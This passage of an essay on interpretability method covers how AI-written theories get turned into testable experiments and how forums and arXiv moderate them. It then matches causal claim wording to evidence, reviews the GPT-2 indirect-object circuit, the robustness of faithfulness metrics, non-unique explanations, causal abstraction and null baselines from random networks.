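Take a composite of many such theories and call it the Tri-Core Resonance Lattice. Its Identity Kernel $K$ holds the model's sense of self, its Meaning Field $M$ weighs what the user writes, and its Drift Governor $D$ pulls the model back when it strays from its role:

$$S_{t+1} = K(S_t) \otimes M(x_t) - D(S_t).$$

The equation can't be kept because none of its symbols has a type or a procedure for computing it. The Identity Kernel can't be kept either, because nobody has said how to find it in a network. The Meaning Field is either a new name for attention or undefined. The Drift Governor is more promising, because people can observe that models sometimes stray from a role and return to it.

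A testable version needs several decisions:

1. The model is Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, whose weights anyone can download.
2. The role is an instruction to reply only in French, at the start of a conversation in which the user writes in English. Software can identify the language of a reply, so nobody has to judge whether the model is "being itself".
3. To make the model stray, the experimenter replaces its latest reply with one in English. In a matched set of conversations, the latest reply stays in French.
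4. The candidate governor is the 20 attention heads that attend most to the instruction as the next reply begins. The experimenter picks them using half of the conversations and tests them on the other half.
5. The intervention stops those heads from attending to the instruction. Doing the same to 20 random heads from the same layers gives a comparison.

Let $p$ be the share of next replies that are in French. If the heads correct straying, blocking them should do more harm after an English reply than after a French one:

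$$G = \big(p^{\text{English}}_{\text{intact}} - p^{\text{English}}_{\text{blocked}}\big) - \big(p^{\text{French}}_{\text{intact}} - p^{\text{French}}_{\text{blocked}}\big).$$

The claim could be that $G$ is at least 10 percentage points higher for the chosen heads than for the random ones. Suppose that blocking the chosen heads lowers the share from 80% to 40% after an English reply, and from 98% to 90% after a French one. The drops are 40 and 8 points, so $G$ is 32 points. If $G$ is near zero for the random heads, the Drift Governor seems to have passed the test.

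But these invented figures have a more ordinary explanation. After a French reply, the model can continue in French by imitating that reply, so losing the instruction has little effect. After an English reply, the instruction is the main remaining cue to use French. $G$ would then be large even if the heads did exactly the same thing in both cases. A governor has to respond to straying, so the claim needs a second prediction, that the chosen heads attend more to the instruction after an English reply than after a French one. If they don't, they only pass on the instruction and are not a governor.

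| In the framework | In the repaired claim | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Any chatbot | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Every other model, including the one that helped write the theory |
| Identity | Replying in French when told to | Character, values and any sense of self |
| Drift Governor | 20 heads picked by a stated rule | The idea of a single purpose-built module |
| Pulls the model back | Two predicted differences between conditions | Any account of how the heads do it |
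| Kernel, Field and equation | Nothing | The unified theory |

The remaining claim lacks nearly everything that made the framework exciting. It is small and may well be false, and its writer would still need to learn what researchers already know about how models follow instructions. Steiner similarly comments that people who claim to advance a field should know its state of the art.

### Rules on forums and preprint servers

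Few readers will do this sort of repair for a stranger, so the places that receive these theories have adopted rules. LessWrong, a forum that hosts a lot of writing on AI safety, publishes its rejections in a *Moderation Log*. In a mid-2025 snapshot of the log, seven of ten rejected posts carried the label "No LLM generated, heavily assisted/co-written, or otherwise reliant work". Two were "Difficult to evaluate, with potential yellow flags", and one was "Not obviously not Language Model". These labels describe where the text came from and how hard it is to assess, and none of them means that a moderator found a mistake.

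LessWrong's current policy requires authors to put text that a model wrote or substantially revised in a marked block that names the model. The site automatically rejects posts if the text outside those blocks scores too high on an AI detector. Authors may still use facts and arguments they developed with a model's help, as long as they write the text themselves, and code is exempt. The moderators justify the policy by saying that readers want to know what the author believes and should be able to ask why. This reasoning applies quite well to theories with equations, since an author who needs a model to explain what a symbol means can't defend the theory.

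Critics usually complain that such rules discard sound work. Neel Nanda said that he often dictates a draft, has Gemini turn it into prose in his style, and then edits the result. He objected that, as he read the policy, he would have had to label several popular posts as AI output, including *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Moderators replied that those posts were fine and had scored zero on the detector. The posts were therefore safe, but this depended more on the detector and the moderators' judgement than on the written rule. A newcomer who worked the same way would probably find it harder to get the benefit of the doubt.

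Other sites prefer labels to rejection. The EA Forum (2026) first asked authors to disclose their use of AI. Some authors disclosed when they didn't need to, while others posted low-effort generated text and claimed to have substantially edited it. Since July 2026 the forum has been trying out automatic labels based on a detector's score.

The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, is under similar pressure. It received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Since October 2026, each author may submit only two new papers a month. TechSpot reported that in May arXiv had also announced one-year bans for authors who submit a model's output without checking it. Its scientific director told CERN Courier (2026) that a suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence",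 such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover note to fill in the real numbers. After the year, some authors remain restricted until they have made several submissions, typically three, of work that has already passed peer review.

This rule penalises carelessness, so an empty theory written with care can escape it. ScienceAlert's *'AI Slop' Is Flooding Science Publishing* points out that there is no equivalent ban for fringe theories or illogical arguments, and that banning every co-author for one person's invented reference seems harsh. The Tri-Core Resonance Lattice with a genuine bibliography would escape suspension, though moderators could still decline it on other grounds. Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could police it at scale.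 *PseudoBench* supports that doubt. Codex's papers cited about five outside sources each, and 3.9% of those looked invented. That is roughly one invented reference for every five or six papers, so most of the papers would contain none for arXiv to find.

### Does it matter who wrote it?

eggsyntax added a reply to readers who had mocked the very idea of using language models in science: an idea is valid or invalid because of its content, whatever produced it. Events have since made this hard to dispute. In 2026 AI systems produced proofs of major mathematical results, and proof checkers, which are programs that verify every step, confirmed them. Anyone who had dismissed those proofs because of their origin would have been wrong.

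Those proofs had exact statements and could be checked reliably with little effort, so readers didn't need to consider who wrote them. The Tri-Core Resonance Lattice has no exact statement and no such check, and a reader could spend a day on it before finding that nothing in it is definite enough to be false. Someone with hundreds of submissions can reasonably use their origin to decide what to read first, but it is unreasonable to treat a rejection as a finding about the theory. Moderators rarely evaluate rejected work in full, so nobody knows how much of it was sound.

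The writer can do more about this than the moderators. If the writer publishes the code, someone else could probably run the French-reply test on their own copy of Llama in an afternoon, and they would get the same value of $G$ whether a person or a chatbot had thought of it.

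## Which experiments support which words

Suppose the French-reply test succeeds, and blocking 20 heads makes Llama reply in French less often. This result supports the claim that blocking these heads affects the language of the reply. It doesn't show whether the heads "encode the instruction", which sounds like a stronger claim. Interpretability papers often use verbs like "encodes", "mediates" and "computes", and each verb requires a different experiment to support it.

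### Three levels of evidence

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) match verbs to experiments using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal questions. Association questions are about whether two things go together. Intervention questions are about what happens when someone changes one of them. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in one particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one level does not settle a question on a higher one.

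The running example is refusal. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that bypasses this training. In the table, $h$ is the activation at one layer, $y$ indicates whether the model refuses, and $do(h := \tilde h)$ means that the experimenter sets $h$ to $\tilde h$.

| Level | Question | Evidence | Wording it supports | Wording that goes too far |
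|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations predict refusal? | $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$ | "Refusal is decodable from this layer" | "This layer computes refusal" |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h)) \neq p(y)$ | "Intervening here affects refusal on the tested prompts" | "This is the refusal mechanism" |
| Counterfactual | For one prompt that jailbroke the model, what change to $h$ would have made it refuse? | The output for that prompt with $h$ changed and the rest of the case held fixed | "With this change, the model would have refused this prompt" | "The change works on other prompts" |

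A successful probe can't support "computes" because an earlier layer might influence both the probed activation $h$ and the refusal. The two would then be correlated even if nothing later in the network used $h$. Setting $h$ directly breaks its link with the earlier layer, so any change in refusal must come from $h$.

The third level, counterfactuals, is less clear. To compute a counterfactual, Pearl works out the hidden factors behind the observed case, makes the change, and recomputes the outcome with those factors fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching performs only the second step. In their example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Someone replaces its layer 5 activation with the one from "The Colosseum is in" and asks whether the model would have answered "Rome".

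Rerunning the same prompt with a changed activation seems enough to support a claim about what the network's output would have been with that activation. Once the experimenter knows the weights, the prompt and any random numbers used to pick tokens, there are no hidden factors, so the rerun gives exactly that output. It can't show that the new activation changed only the represented location of a building, and not its century or type. This difficulty in attaching a concept to an activation also arises for claims about interventions, the second level of Pearl's causal hierarchy.

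Joshi and colleagues also sort common phrases by level. They assign "correlates with", "predicts" and "is decodable from" to association; "affects", "mediates" and "is sufficient for" to intervention; and "encodes", "represents", "computes", "stores" and "the circuit" to the third level. The scheme distinguishes "is decodable from" from "affects" well, but the third-level phrases have little to do with single cases. They are mostly strong claims that need more than one successful intervention. "The circuit" also suggests that there is no other circuit, and Joshi and colleagues concede that uniqueness is not really a matter of levels.

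### How often the wording outruns the method

Joshi and colleagues applied the scheme to 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. They gave each claim one level for its method and another for its wording. The gap between the two is two levels when the method is a trained probe and the wording is that the model "encodes" something, and one level when the method is activation patching and the wording is "the circuit".

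Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 (53.5%, 95% interval about 44% to 63%) had wording that a reader could take as stronger than the method supports. The gap was one level for 76 claims and two for 23. In 12 of the 99, the gap came only from a conventional verb or the word "the", and excluding those 12 lowers the rate to 47%. Gaps were as common in the rest of a paper as in the abstract, so lack of space doesn't explain them. Papers that looked for circuits had the highest average rate, 64%, and applied papers had the lowest, 35%.

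A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, extracted and classified the claims under human oversight. Seven models from six developers, including Opus 4.5, then classified the same claims from written instructions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the models' agreement was 0.66 for the level of the method and 0.56 for the level of the wording, which is below Joshi and colleagues' target of 0.6. All seven agreed on the level of the wording for only about a third of the claims.

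The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% when DeepSeek V3 annotated them to 66% when Mistral Large did. When Opus 4.5 repeated the task with a fixed prompt, its figure fell from 53.5% to 41.9%, which is outside the published interval. That interval accounts for the choice of papers but not the choice of annotator, so the result supports little more precise than "roughly half".

People might not do much better. In *Position*, a separate paper on causal claims in interpretability, Lin and Liu (2026) had two people code 30 papers from their titles and abstracts. On a similar scale, the coders' agreement was 0.56 on what kind of causal claim an abstract made and 0.26 on whether the paper disclosed its assumptions. Some of the disagreement is probably because the sentences themselves are unclear.

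Joshi and colleagues warn readers not to cite the gap rate as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. They measured what a reader could wrongly take from a sentence, and a sentence can overstate a sound result. For example, they rated one paper's claim of "fully reverse-engineering" an algorithm as stronger than its methods supported, even though several groups had replicated the paper's findings.

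### A circuit with named parts

*Interpretability in the Wild* describes the best-known circuit in a language model. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The researchers generated sentences like this from 15 templates and measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other one. Over 100,000 sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

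A person could do the task by listing the names so far, dropping any that occurs twice, and giving the one that remains. The researchers claim that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out roughly this procedure. They found the heads with path patching, a form of activation patching that follows one route at a time:

1. Run the model on the original sentence, and on a version with three unrelated names.
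2. Take one head's output from the second run and insert it into the first, but only on the direct route to a chosen destination, such as the logits.
3. See how far the logit difference changes.
4. Make the heads that mattered the new destination, and repeat to find the heads that influence them.

They sorted the heads into seven classes and named each class after its apparent role ("S" stands for the subject, John).

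| Name | Claimed role | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | Copy the remaining name to the output | Patching them lowers the logit difference. A name they attend to is among their top five tokens over 95% of the time, against under 20% for an average head. |
| Negative name movers | Lower the logits of names they attend to | Patching them raises the logit difference. The same copying test with the sign reversed gives 98%, against 12%. |
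| S-inhibition heads | Keep the name movers from attending to "John" | Patching them makes the name movers attend more to the first "John". |
| Duplicate token heads | Signal that a name has occurred before | They attend from the second "John" to the first, and to earlier copies of a token in random text. |
| Induction heads | Give the same signal by another route | They attend to the token after the first "John", and pass the prefix-matching and copying tests. |
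| Previous token heads | Supply the record that induction heads match on | They attend one token back, and patching their route to the induction heads changes the logit difference. |
| Backup name movers | Take over when the name movers are missing | With the name movers ablated, the logit difference falls by only 5%, and these heads now affect the output. |

The evidence for "name mover" is strong because an intervention and a separate test of what the heads write both support it. The evidence for the duplicate token and induction heads is more mixed. Patching in outputs that signalled a different position for the first "John" had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing the name but not the position had under 8%. This is good evidence that these heads pass on a position, but the researchers list checks they skipped for lack of time, including whether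 the weights of the duplicate token heads really copy positions.

Some of the names also describe the heads poorly. In this circuit, the output of the induction heads serves as a pointer to a position rather than a prediction of the next token. Only four of the eight backup name movers behaved much like name movers before the ablation. Head 10.7, one of the two negative name movers, also suppresses earlier tokens that aren't names.

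A descriptive name can also lead readers to the wrong mechanism. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an account of this circuit that GPT-5 gave from memory. The account lists the main classes of head, but describes the S-inhibition heads as suppressing the subject's logit, whereas the original paper claims they change where the name movers attend. It also credits the work to Anthropic, although the researchers were at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their study, where annotators may agree with each other because they saw the literature in training.

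### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

*Interpretability in the Wild* also tests the circuit as a whole. Let $M$ be the full set of heads, $C$ the circuit, and $F(S)$ the average logit difference after ablating every head outside a set $S$. Ablating a head here means replacing its output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, which removes the information about which name is right but keeps the information that a name should come next.

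| Test | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | $\lvert F(M) - F(C) \rvert$ is small | 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so the circuit achieves 87% of the model's logit difference |
| Completeness | $\lvert F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \rvert$ is small for every subset $K$ of $C$ | Small for random subsets and for whole classes of heads, but up to 3.09 for subsets found by a search |
| Minimality | For every head $v$, some $K$ makes $\lvert F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K) \rvert$ large | At least 1% of the original logit difference for every head |

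The completeness criterion is needed because of the backup heads. Suppose a circuit contains the name movers but not their backups. It does the task well, so it is faithful. If the experimenter removes the name movers from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails but the model's performance barely changes, which shows that the circuit is incomplete.

"Interpretability in the Wild" also tests a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so the smaller circuit scores better on faithfulness alone. It did much worse than the full circuit when random heads or whole classes of heads were removed.

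A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to check, so the researchers also searched for subsets that made the circuit and model differ greatly, adding heads to $K$ one at a time. The worst subset found left a difference of 3.09 between circuit and model, 87% of the original logit difference, and the smaller circuit did about equally badly under this search. The full circuit therefore fails the paper's hardest test. Lin and Liu rate the paper as containing no falsifiability test, which seems unfair, since the paper openly reports that the circuit failed this one.

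The circuit also depends on the model's MLPs, which nobody explained. The researchers left them all running, and when they ablated every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. The faithfulness result supports the claim "these 26 heads, with the MLPs intact, recover most of the logit difference on average", but not the stronger claim "GPT-2 small does the task with these 26 heads".

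The circuit led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. When a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" was added, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence was about John, whose name was already repeated, the rate was 0.4%. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, but the result still supports the part of the explanation about detecting repeated names.

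A circuit can pass the formal tests for faithfulness, completeness and minimality and still contain parts it doesn't need. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván describe a toy model in which part A does the task alone, while two other parts always output +1 and −1 and cancel out. The set of all three parts passes the tests, although A alone passes them too and is much smaller. The minimality test misses the useless pair because it checks one part at a time, and removing just one of the pair ruins the output.

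The set of A and +1 counts as incomplete, but removing +1 makes it complete. The formula doesn't cover additions, although most people would expect an incomplete circuit to need something added. A writer who calls a circuit "complete" or "minimal" should therefore give the formula, because the word may not have its everyday meaning.

### One circuit, many scores

The figure of 87% depends heavily on how the researchers did the ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identify six choices that an experimenter has to make:

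- how finely to divide the network, for example into heads or neurons;
- whether to ablate parts, connections between parts, or whole paths;
- what to put in place of the original value;
- whether to ablate at every token or only at some;
- whether to destroy the right answer in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

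The choice of what to ablate affects which word the result supports. If ablating the circuit destroys the behaviour, something in the circuit is necessary for it. If the behaviour survives ablating everything else, the circuit is sufficient for it under that ablation. The 87% figure comes from ablating everything outside the circuit.

Miller and colleagues then varied the choices for the circuit in GPT-2 small. *Interpretability in the Wild* had described the circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating heads, which leaves every connection among the remaining heads in place. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections outside the circuit, the score rose to nearly 150%, according to their forum post, also titled *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*. A score above 100% means that the isolated circuit separates the two names more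 strongly than the full model does, so it is no better than a score the same distance below 100%. The circuit described in *Interpretability in the Wild* was therefore less faithful than the one tested there.

The score fell when Miller and colleagues ablated at every token, and when they replaced each head's output with its value from a single other sentence instead of an average. It was also higher for sentences that mention the names in the order John, Mary, John than for those with the order Mary, John, John.

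A circuit's score can depend on whether we average across sentences before or after dividing its logit difference by the model's. Suppose the model's logit difference is 1 on one sentence and 5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 on both. Averaging first gives 3/3, or 100%. Dividing first gives 300% and 60%, which average to 180%. *Interpretability in the Wild* averaged first, and the post calls the other order more natural. But averaging first is defensible, because the ratio for a single sentence becomes very large when the model's logit difference is close to zero, and some sentences scored over 10,000%. The example also shows that a circuit can score 100% on average without matching the model on either sentence.

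This seems to happen in practice. Miller and colleagues found that results vary widely between individual sentences. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the sentences where the circuit and the model differ most, and found that the circuit fails to behave like the model even on some ordinary sentences from the task.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the task cannot be separated from the ablation. Replacing the outputs with averages over sentences that all call for a name preserves the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to select the right name. Replacing the outputs with zeros removes that information too, so the circuit must also include the components that determine that a name comes next. The two ablations answer different questions, both reasonable, and the phrase "the circuit for this task" doesn't specify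 which one the researcher asked.

Asking a different question can yield a much smaller circuit. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer. They copied those heads' activations from a second sentence and checked whether the model now gave the second sentence's answer. Three heads were enough in GPT-2 small, and two were enough in each of five models with the same architecture that differed from one another only in their random seed. A result about GPT-2 small therefore doesn't establish how transformers in general do this task. Whether the evidence singles out one circuit even within GPT-2 small is a separate question, known as identifiability.

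### Four tests of a head's role

Claims about a single head raise the same problem on a smaller scale. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) separates four kinds of evidence that papers often treat as one. The study tests three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on short questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. Its main example is time arithmetic in a Qwen model, with questions such as "What time is it 3 hours after 2:00?"

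| Evidence | Question | Result for time arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Does ablation damage the behaviour? | Ablating five heads lowers the right answer's log-probability by 1.875, and by at most 0.486 for other kinds of question |
| Decodability | Can a probe read task information from the activation? | Yes |
| Same-prompt repair | Does restoring the leading head's own activation undo the damage? | It repairs 0.82 of the damage at the tokens of the question, and 0.06 at the answer |
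| Transfer | Does the head's activation carry the computation into another prompt? | The source prompt's answer gains 1.209, against 1.338 for the control |

"Necessity" here means only that ablation does damage. Joshi and colleagues count "necessary" as a third-level word that ablation can't support, so the two papers use it differently.

The transfer test checks whether the leading head represents the operation, addition or subtraction, as many researchers would be ready to write after the first three tests. Quirke took the head's activation from a question that asks for addition ("3 hours after 2:00") and inserted it into one that asks for subtraction ("3 hours before 2:00"). If the activation represents addition, the answer should move from 11:00 towards 5:00. The addition answer became about 3.4 times as probable, which appears to support the claim.

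The control uses a source and a target that require the same operation but differ in other ways, so there is no change of operation to transfer. The source's answer still became about 3.8 times as probable. Other candidate answers also became more probable, including ones in an impossible format, so the head passed on something broader than addition. The head is in the first layer, where its input contains only tokens and their positions, so it is unlikely to hold the result of much computation.

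None of the other heads that passed the repair test transferred a computation cleanly either. For instance, restoring one head in the Llama model repaired all the damage on questions about digits, but moving its activation to another prompt changed the log-probability by only 0.001.

The evidence that these heads are "decodable" is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the reported probe results don't show that the specific operation can be read reliably. For one Mistral head on comparison questions, the heads selected with it can be used to identify the question as a comparison 91% of the time. But a probe on the head itself identifies which of the five comparisons the question asks for only 4% of the time, which is worse than guessing. For a head on date questions, the figure is 56% with two options. The table of probe results has no such figure for the time-arithmetic head. If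 a probe can't read the operation from an activation, it is unsurprising that moving the activation doesn't transfer the operation. A cleaner demonstration would use heads from which a probe reads the operation reliably.

Quirke also notes that the full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, with 25 questions per type, and that the original transfer results lack complete confidence intervals. The test might miss a real effect. When Quirke used the same general method to add a known function vector to a prompt that left the task open, success rose from 27% to 80%. But the same vector failed completely when the prompt explicitly asked for something else, as prompts in the time-arithmetic test do. Quirke therefore claims only that the first three kinds of evidence don't establish the fourth, not that these models lack a transferable "add" signal.

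### Is "encodes" harmless shorthand?

Researchers could reply that this is pedantic. When they write that a layer encodes sentiment, they mean that a probe can read sentiment from it, and their colleagues know this. Joshi and colleagues accept that people often use the word this way. The checklist at the end of their paper lists "X encodes Y" as a claim about association, although their instructions to annotators put "encodes" on the third level. If "encodes" claimed only an association, many of the two-level gaps would disappear.

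But that inconsistency is also a good reason to doubt the reply. Shorthand is harmless if everyone expands it the same way, but here researchers who wrote a paper about wording expanded it in two ways. Readers outside the field are even less likely to pick the intended meaning.

A practical check is to replace "encodes" with "is decodable from" and see whether the conclusion still follows. If sentiment is decodable from layer 12, a probe there can sort reviews. But finding that deception is decodable from layer 12 doesn't show that removing that direction will stop the model deceiving people, which would have to be tested with an intervention. This kind of inference failed in Eftekharizadeh's experiments, where erasing a direction that decoded accurately barely changed the models' explanations.

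The exact phrase is two words longer, and some papers already use this kind of wording. Joshi and colleagues praise a 2026 paper on probes in production systems for sentences such as "probes fail to generalise", which describe what the method did without making claims about what happens inside the model. A paper that uses "encodes" can define it once, for example as "linearly decodable", and then draw only the conclusions that this definition allows. The definition belongs in the abstract if the word appears there, since many readers will read only the abstract.

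## Whether an explanation is unique and better than chance

Even a carefully worded explanation may be just one of many that fit the evidence equally well. For example, the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small passed most of its tests, but the model's 144 heads form about 10⁴³ possible sets, too many for anyone to run the same tests on all of them. A paper's method might also have produced an equally convincing explanation for a network that had learned nothing.

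An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence rules out its rivals. Explanations that the evidence doesn't distinguish form an equivalence class, and the evidence supports only what they all have in common. The class depends on which tests are available. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, so nobody can tell which is which without a magnet.

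### Two autoencoders for the same activations

An autoencoder reconstructs an activation vector $x$ as $Wz$, where $z$ lists the feature values and the columns of $W$ are the feature directions. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$Wz = (WM^{-1})(Mz),$$

so a second autoencoder with directions $WM^{-1}$ and feature values $Mz$ gives exactly the same reconstruction. A sparse autoencoder must also keep most feature values at zero, which excludes most choices of $M$ but not always all of them.

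Suppose a network places the eight compass words evenly around a circle. Autoencoder A uses the directions of "east" and "north", and autoencoder B uses those two directions rotated by 45 degrees.

| Word | Feature values in A | Feature values in B |
|---|---|---|
| east | 1, 0 | 0.71, −0.71 |
| northeast | 0.71, 0.71 | 1, 0 |
| north | 0, 1 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| northwest | −0.71, 0.71 | 0, 1 |

The other four words have the same values with the signs reversed. Both autoencoders reconstruct every word perfectly, and both use one feature for four of the words and two for the rest, so they are equally sparse. Someone who studies A will label its features "east" and "north" and may conclude that the network builds "northeast" out of them, while someone who studies B may conclude that it builds "north" out of "northeast" and "northwest". The evidence favours neither conclusion, but it supports the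 claim that the words lie on a circle in compass order, which is true in both coordinate systems.

If "north" and "east" were more common in the training text than "northeast", A would be sparser on average, so training would favour it. But this would mostly reflect the text and wouldn't show which directions the network's later layers use.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used data with known features to test whether autoencoders that reconstruct the data well also find the right features. They generated 100-dimensional vectors by adding together about 20 features at a time from a list of 3,200, some common and some rare. Four types of sparse autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, so their reconstruction scores didn't show which had found more of the true features. Three recovered only 7–9% of them, almost all common ones,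 and the fourth recovered 43%.

Extra evidence can narrow the set of explanations that fit the data equally well. Joshi and colleagues describe an autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown concepts. Under stated assumptions, it provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale. But it can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the pairs.

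### Every explanation of a very small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) chose networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They looked for explanations in two ways.

One way was to find circuits and then interpret them. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR without error. For each of these, they listed every labelling of its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with its activations, which gave 536 labellings per circuit on average and 45,543 in total.

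The other method was to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. They took two formulas for XOR and searched for neurons that could represent each formula's intermediate steps. To test a match, they took the value of a step from a run on one input and inserted it into a run on another, both in the formula and in the network. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of input pairs for which the two outputs agree. They found 159 matches with perfect IIA, including some for each formula.

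These totals overstate how many different explanations there are. Méloux and colleagues list the matching formulas for another network of the same size, including "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)". Both match the same neurons, and the second just reverses how each neuron's values are interpreted. Some of the circuit labellings are also very close. Two of them differ only in the gate assigned to the output neuron, and those gates give different outputs only for a combination of values that the neuron never receives.

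Other differences are real, because two circuits that use different neurons imply different results for an ablation, and many of the 85 circuits differ in this way. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search.

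Explanations of large language models might be less ambiguous, because these models have to use the same parts for many tasks. Méloux and colleagues found some support for this. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations per gate, although the number stopped falling noticeably after four gates. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone. Each of these, combined with the intact earlier layers, is a perfect circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least 3,209.

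Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the simplest circuit didn't single out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good enough reason to reject a completely different explanation.

### Causal abstraction

The algorithm-first search comes from a theory called causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm's steps correspond to interventions on the network that have the same effects. Nobody can search a language model exhaustively for such a correspondence, so researchers train one:

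1. Choose an algorithm with an intermediate variable. For the task of completing a sentence with the right name, the variable could record whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA.
2. Apply an invertible function $\phi$, called an alignment map, to the activations at one layer, and reserve part of the result for the variable.
3. Run the network on two sentences, and replace the reserved part from the first with the reserved part from the second.
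4. Undo $\phi$, let the network finish, and compare its output with what the algorithm gives after the same replacement.
5. Adjust $\phi$ until the two agree as often as possible.

The prompt "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" has the order ABBA, and the correct answer is "Juana". If the experimenter replaces the order variable's value with the value from an ABAB sentence, the algorithm outputs "Kristi", and the network should too.

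Most researchers have allowed only linear maps, usually rotations, but the definition doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task, in the sense that researchers usually test. The proof makes four further assumptions:

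- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

Roughly, this is because $\phi$ can act as a lookup table. The activations at a layer determine the input, so a flexible enough function can convert them into the value the algorithm's variable would have. After the intervention replaces that value, the inverse of $\phi$ can return activations that lead to the algorithm's answer. The intervention then succeeds even if the network never computed the variable, because $\phi$ computes it instead.

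The theorem establishes only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. They used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and the name task above. With a nonlinear map, IIA reached 100% in models with random weights, which can't do the task. It was also very high for the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. The theorem doesn't cover either case, because it assumes a network that solves the task.

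Although the proof covers any algorithm, the experiments did not find a successful map for every algorithm tested. In a small network that compares pairs of vectors, one of three candidate algorithms stayed at about 50% IIA with every map. Sutter and colleagues think that a larger map would have succeeded.

The natural response is to restrict the maps. Linear maps did much better in this respect. In the largest Pythia model, their IIA roughly followed the model's own accuracy during training and came close to 100% only at the end. But restricting the maps to linear ones makes sense only if the network stores the variable linearly, a hypothesis that Smith considers speculative in its strong form. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network itself, so they may have learned part of the task too. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case.

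Another of their results suggests a better restriction. The nonlinear map failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. A researcher can require an alignment map to work on new names without assuming anything about linearity. Training the same kind of map on a random network would also help, because a map that scores 100% there is too flexible to provide evidence about a trained network.

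### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of its brain whose signals predicted the emotional content of the pictures. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. If each of 10,000 regions has a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, for example, about ten will appear to respond by chance.

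*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem and needs the same kind of check. A null baseline is the result that a method gives where there is nothing to find. For a probe, this could be its accuracy on a network with random weights. If $B$ random networks give scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$ and the trained network gives $T$, then

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}.$$

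With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are just enough for the usual threshold of 0.05.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to BERT, an older language model, with 100 random versions for comparison. Linear probes for whether a film review is positive did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but they weren't significantly better than probes on the random versions at any layer. Probes for parts of speech were significantly better only at the middle layers. Probes can work on a random network because it doesn't erase its input. The word "awful" produces different activations from "superb" whatever the weights are, so a probe can learn to tell them apart.

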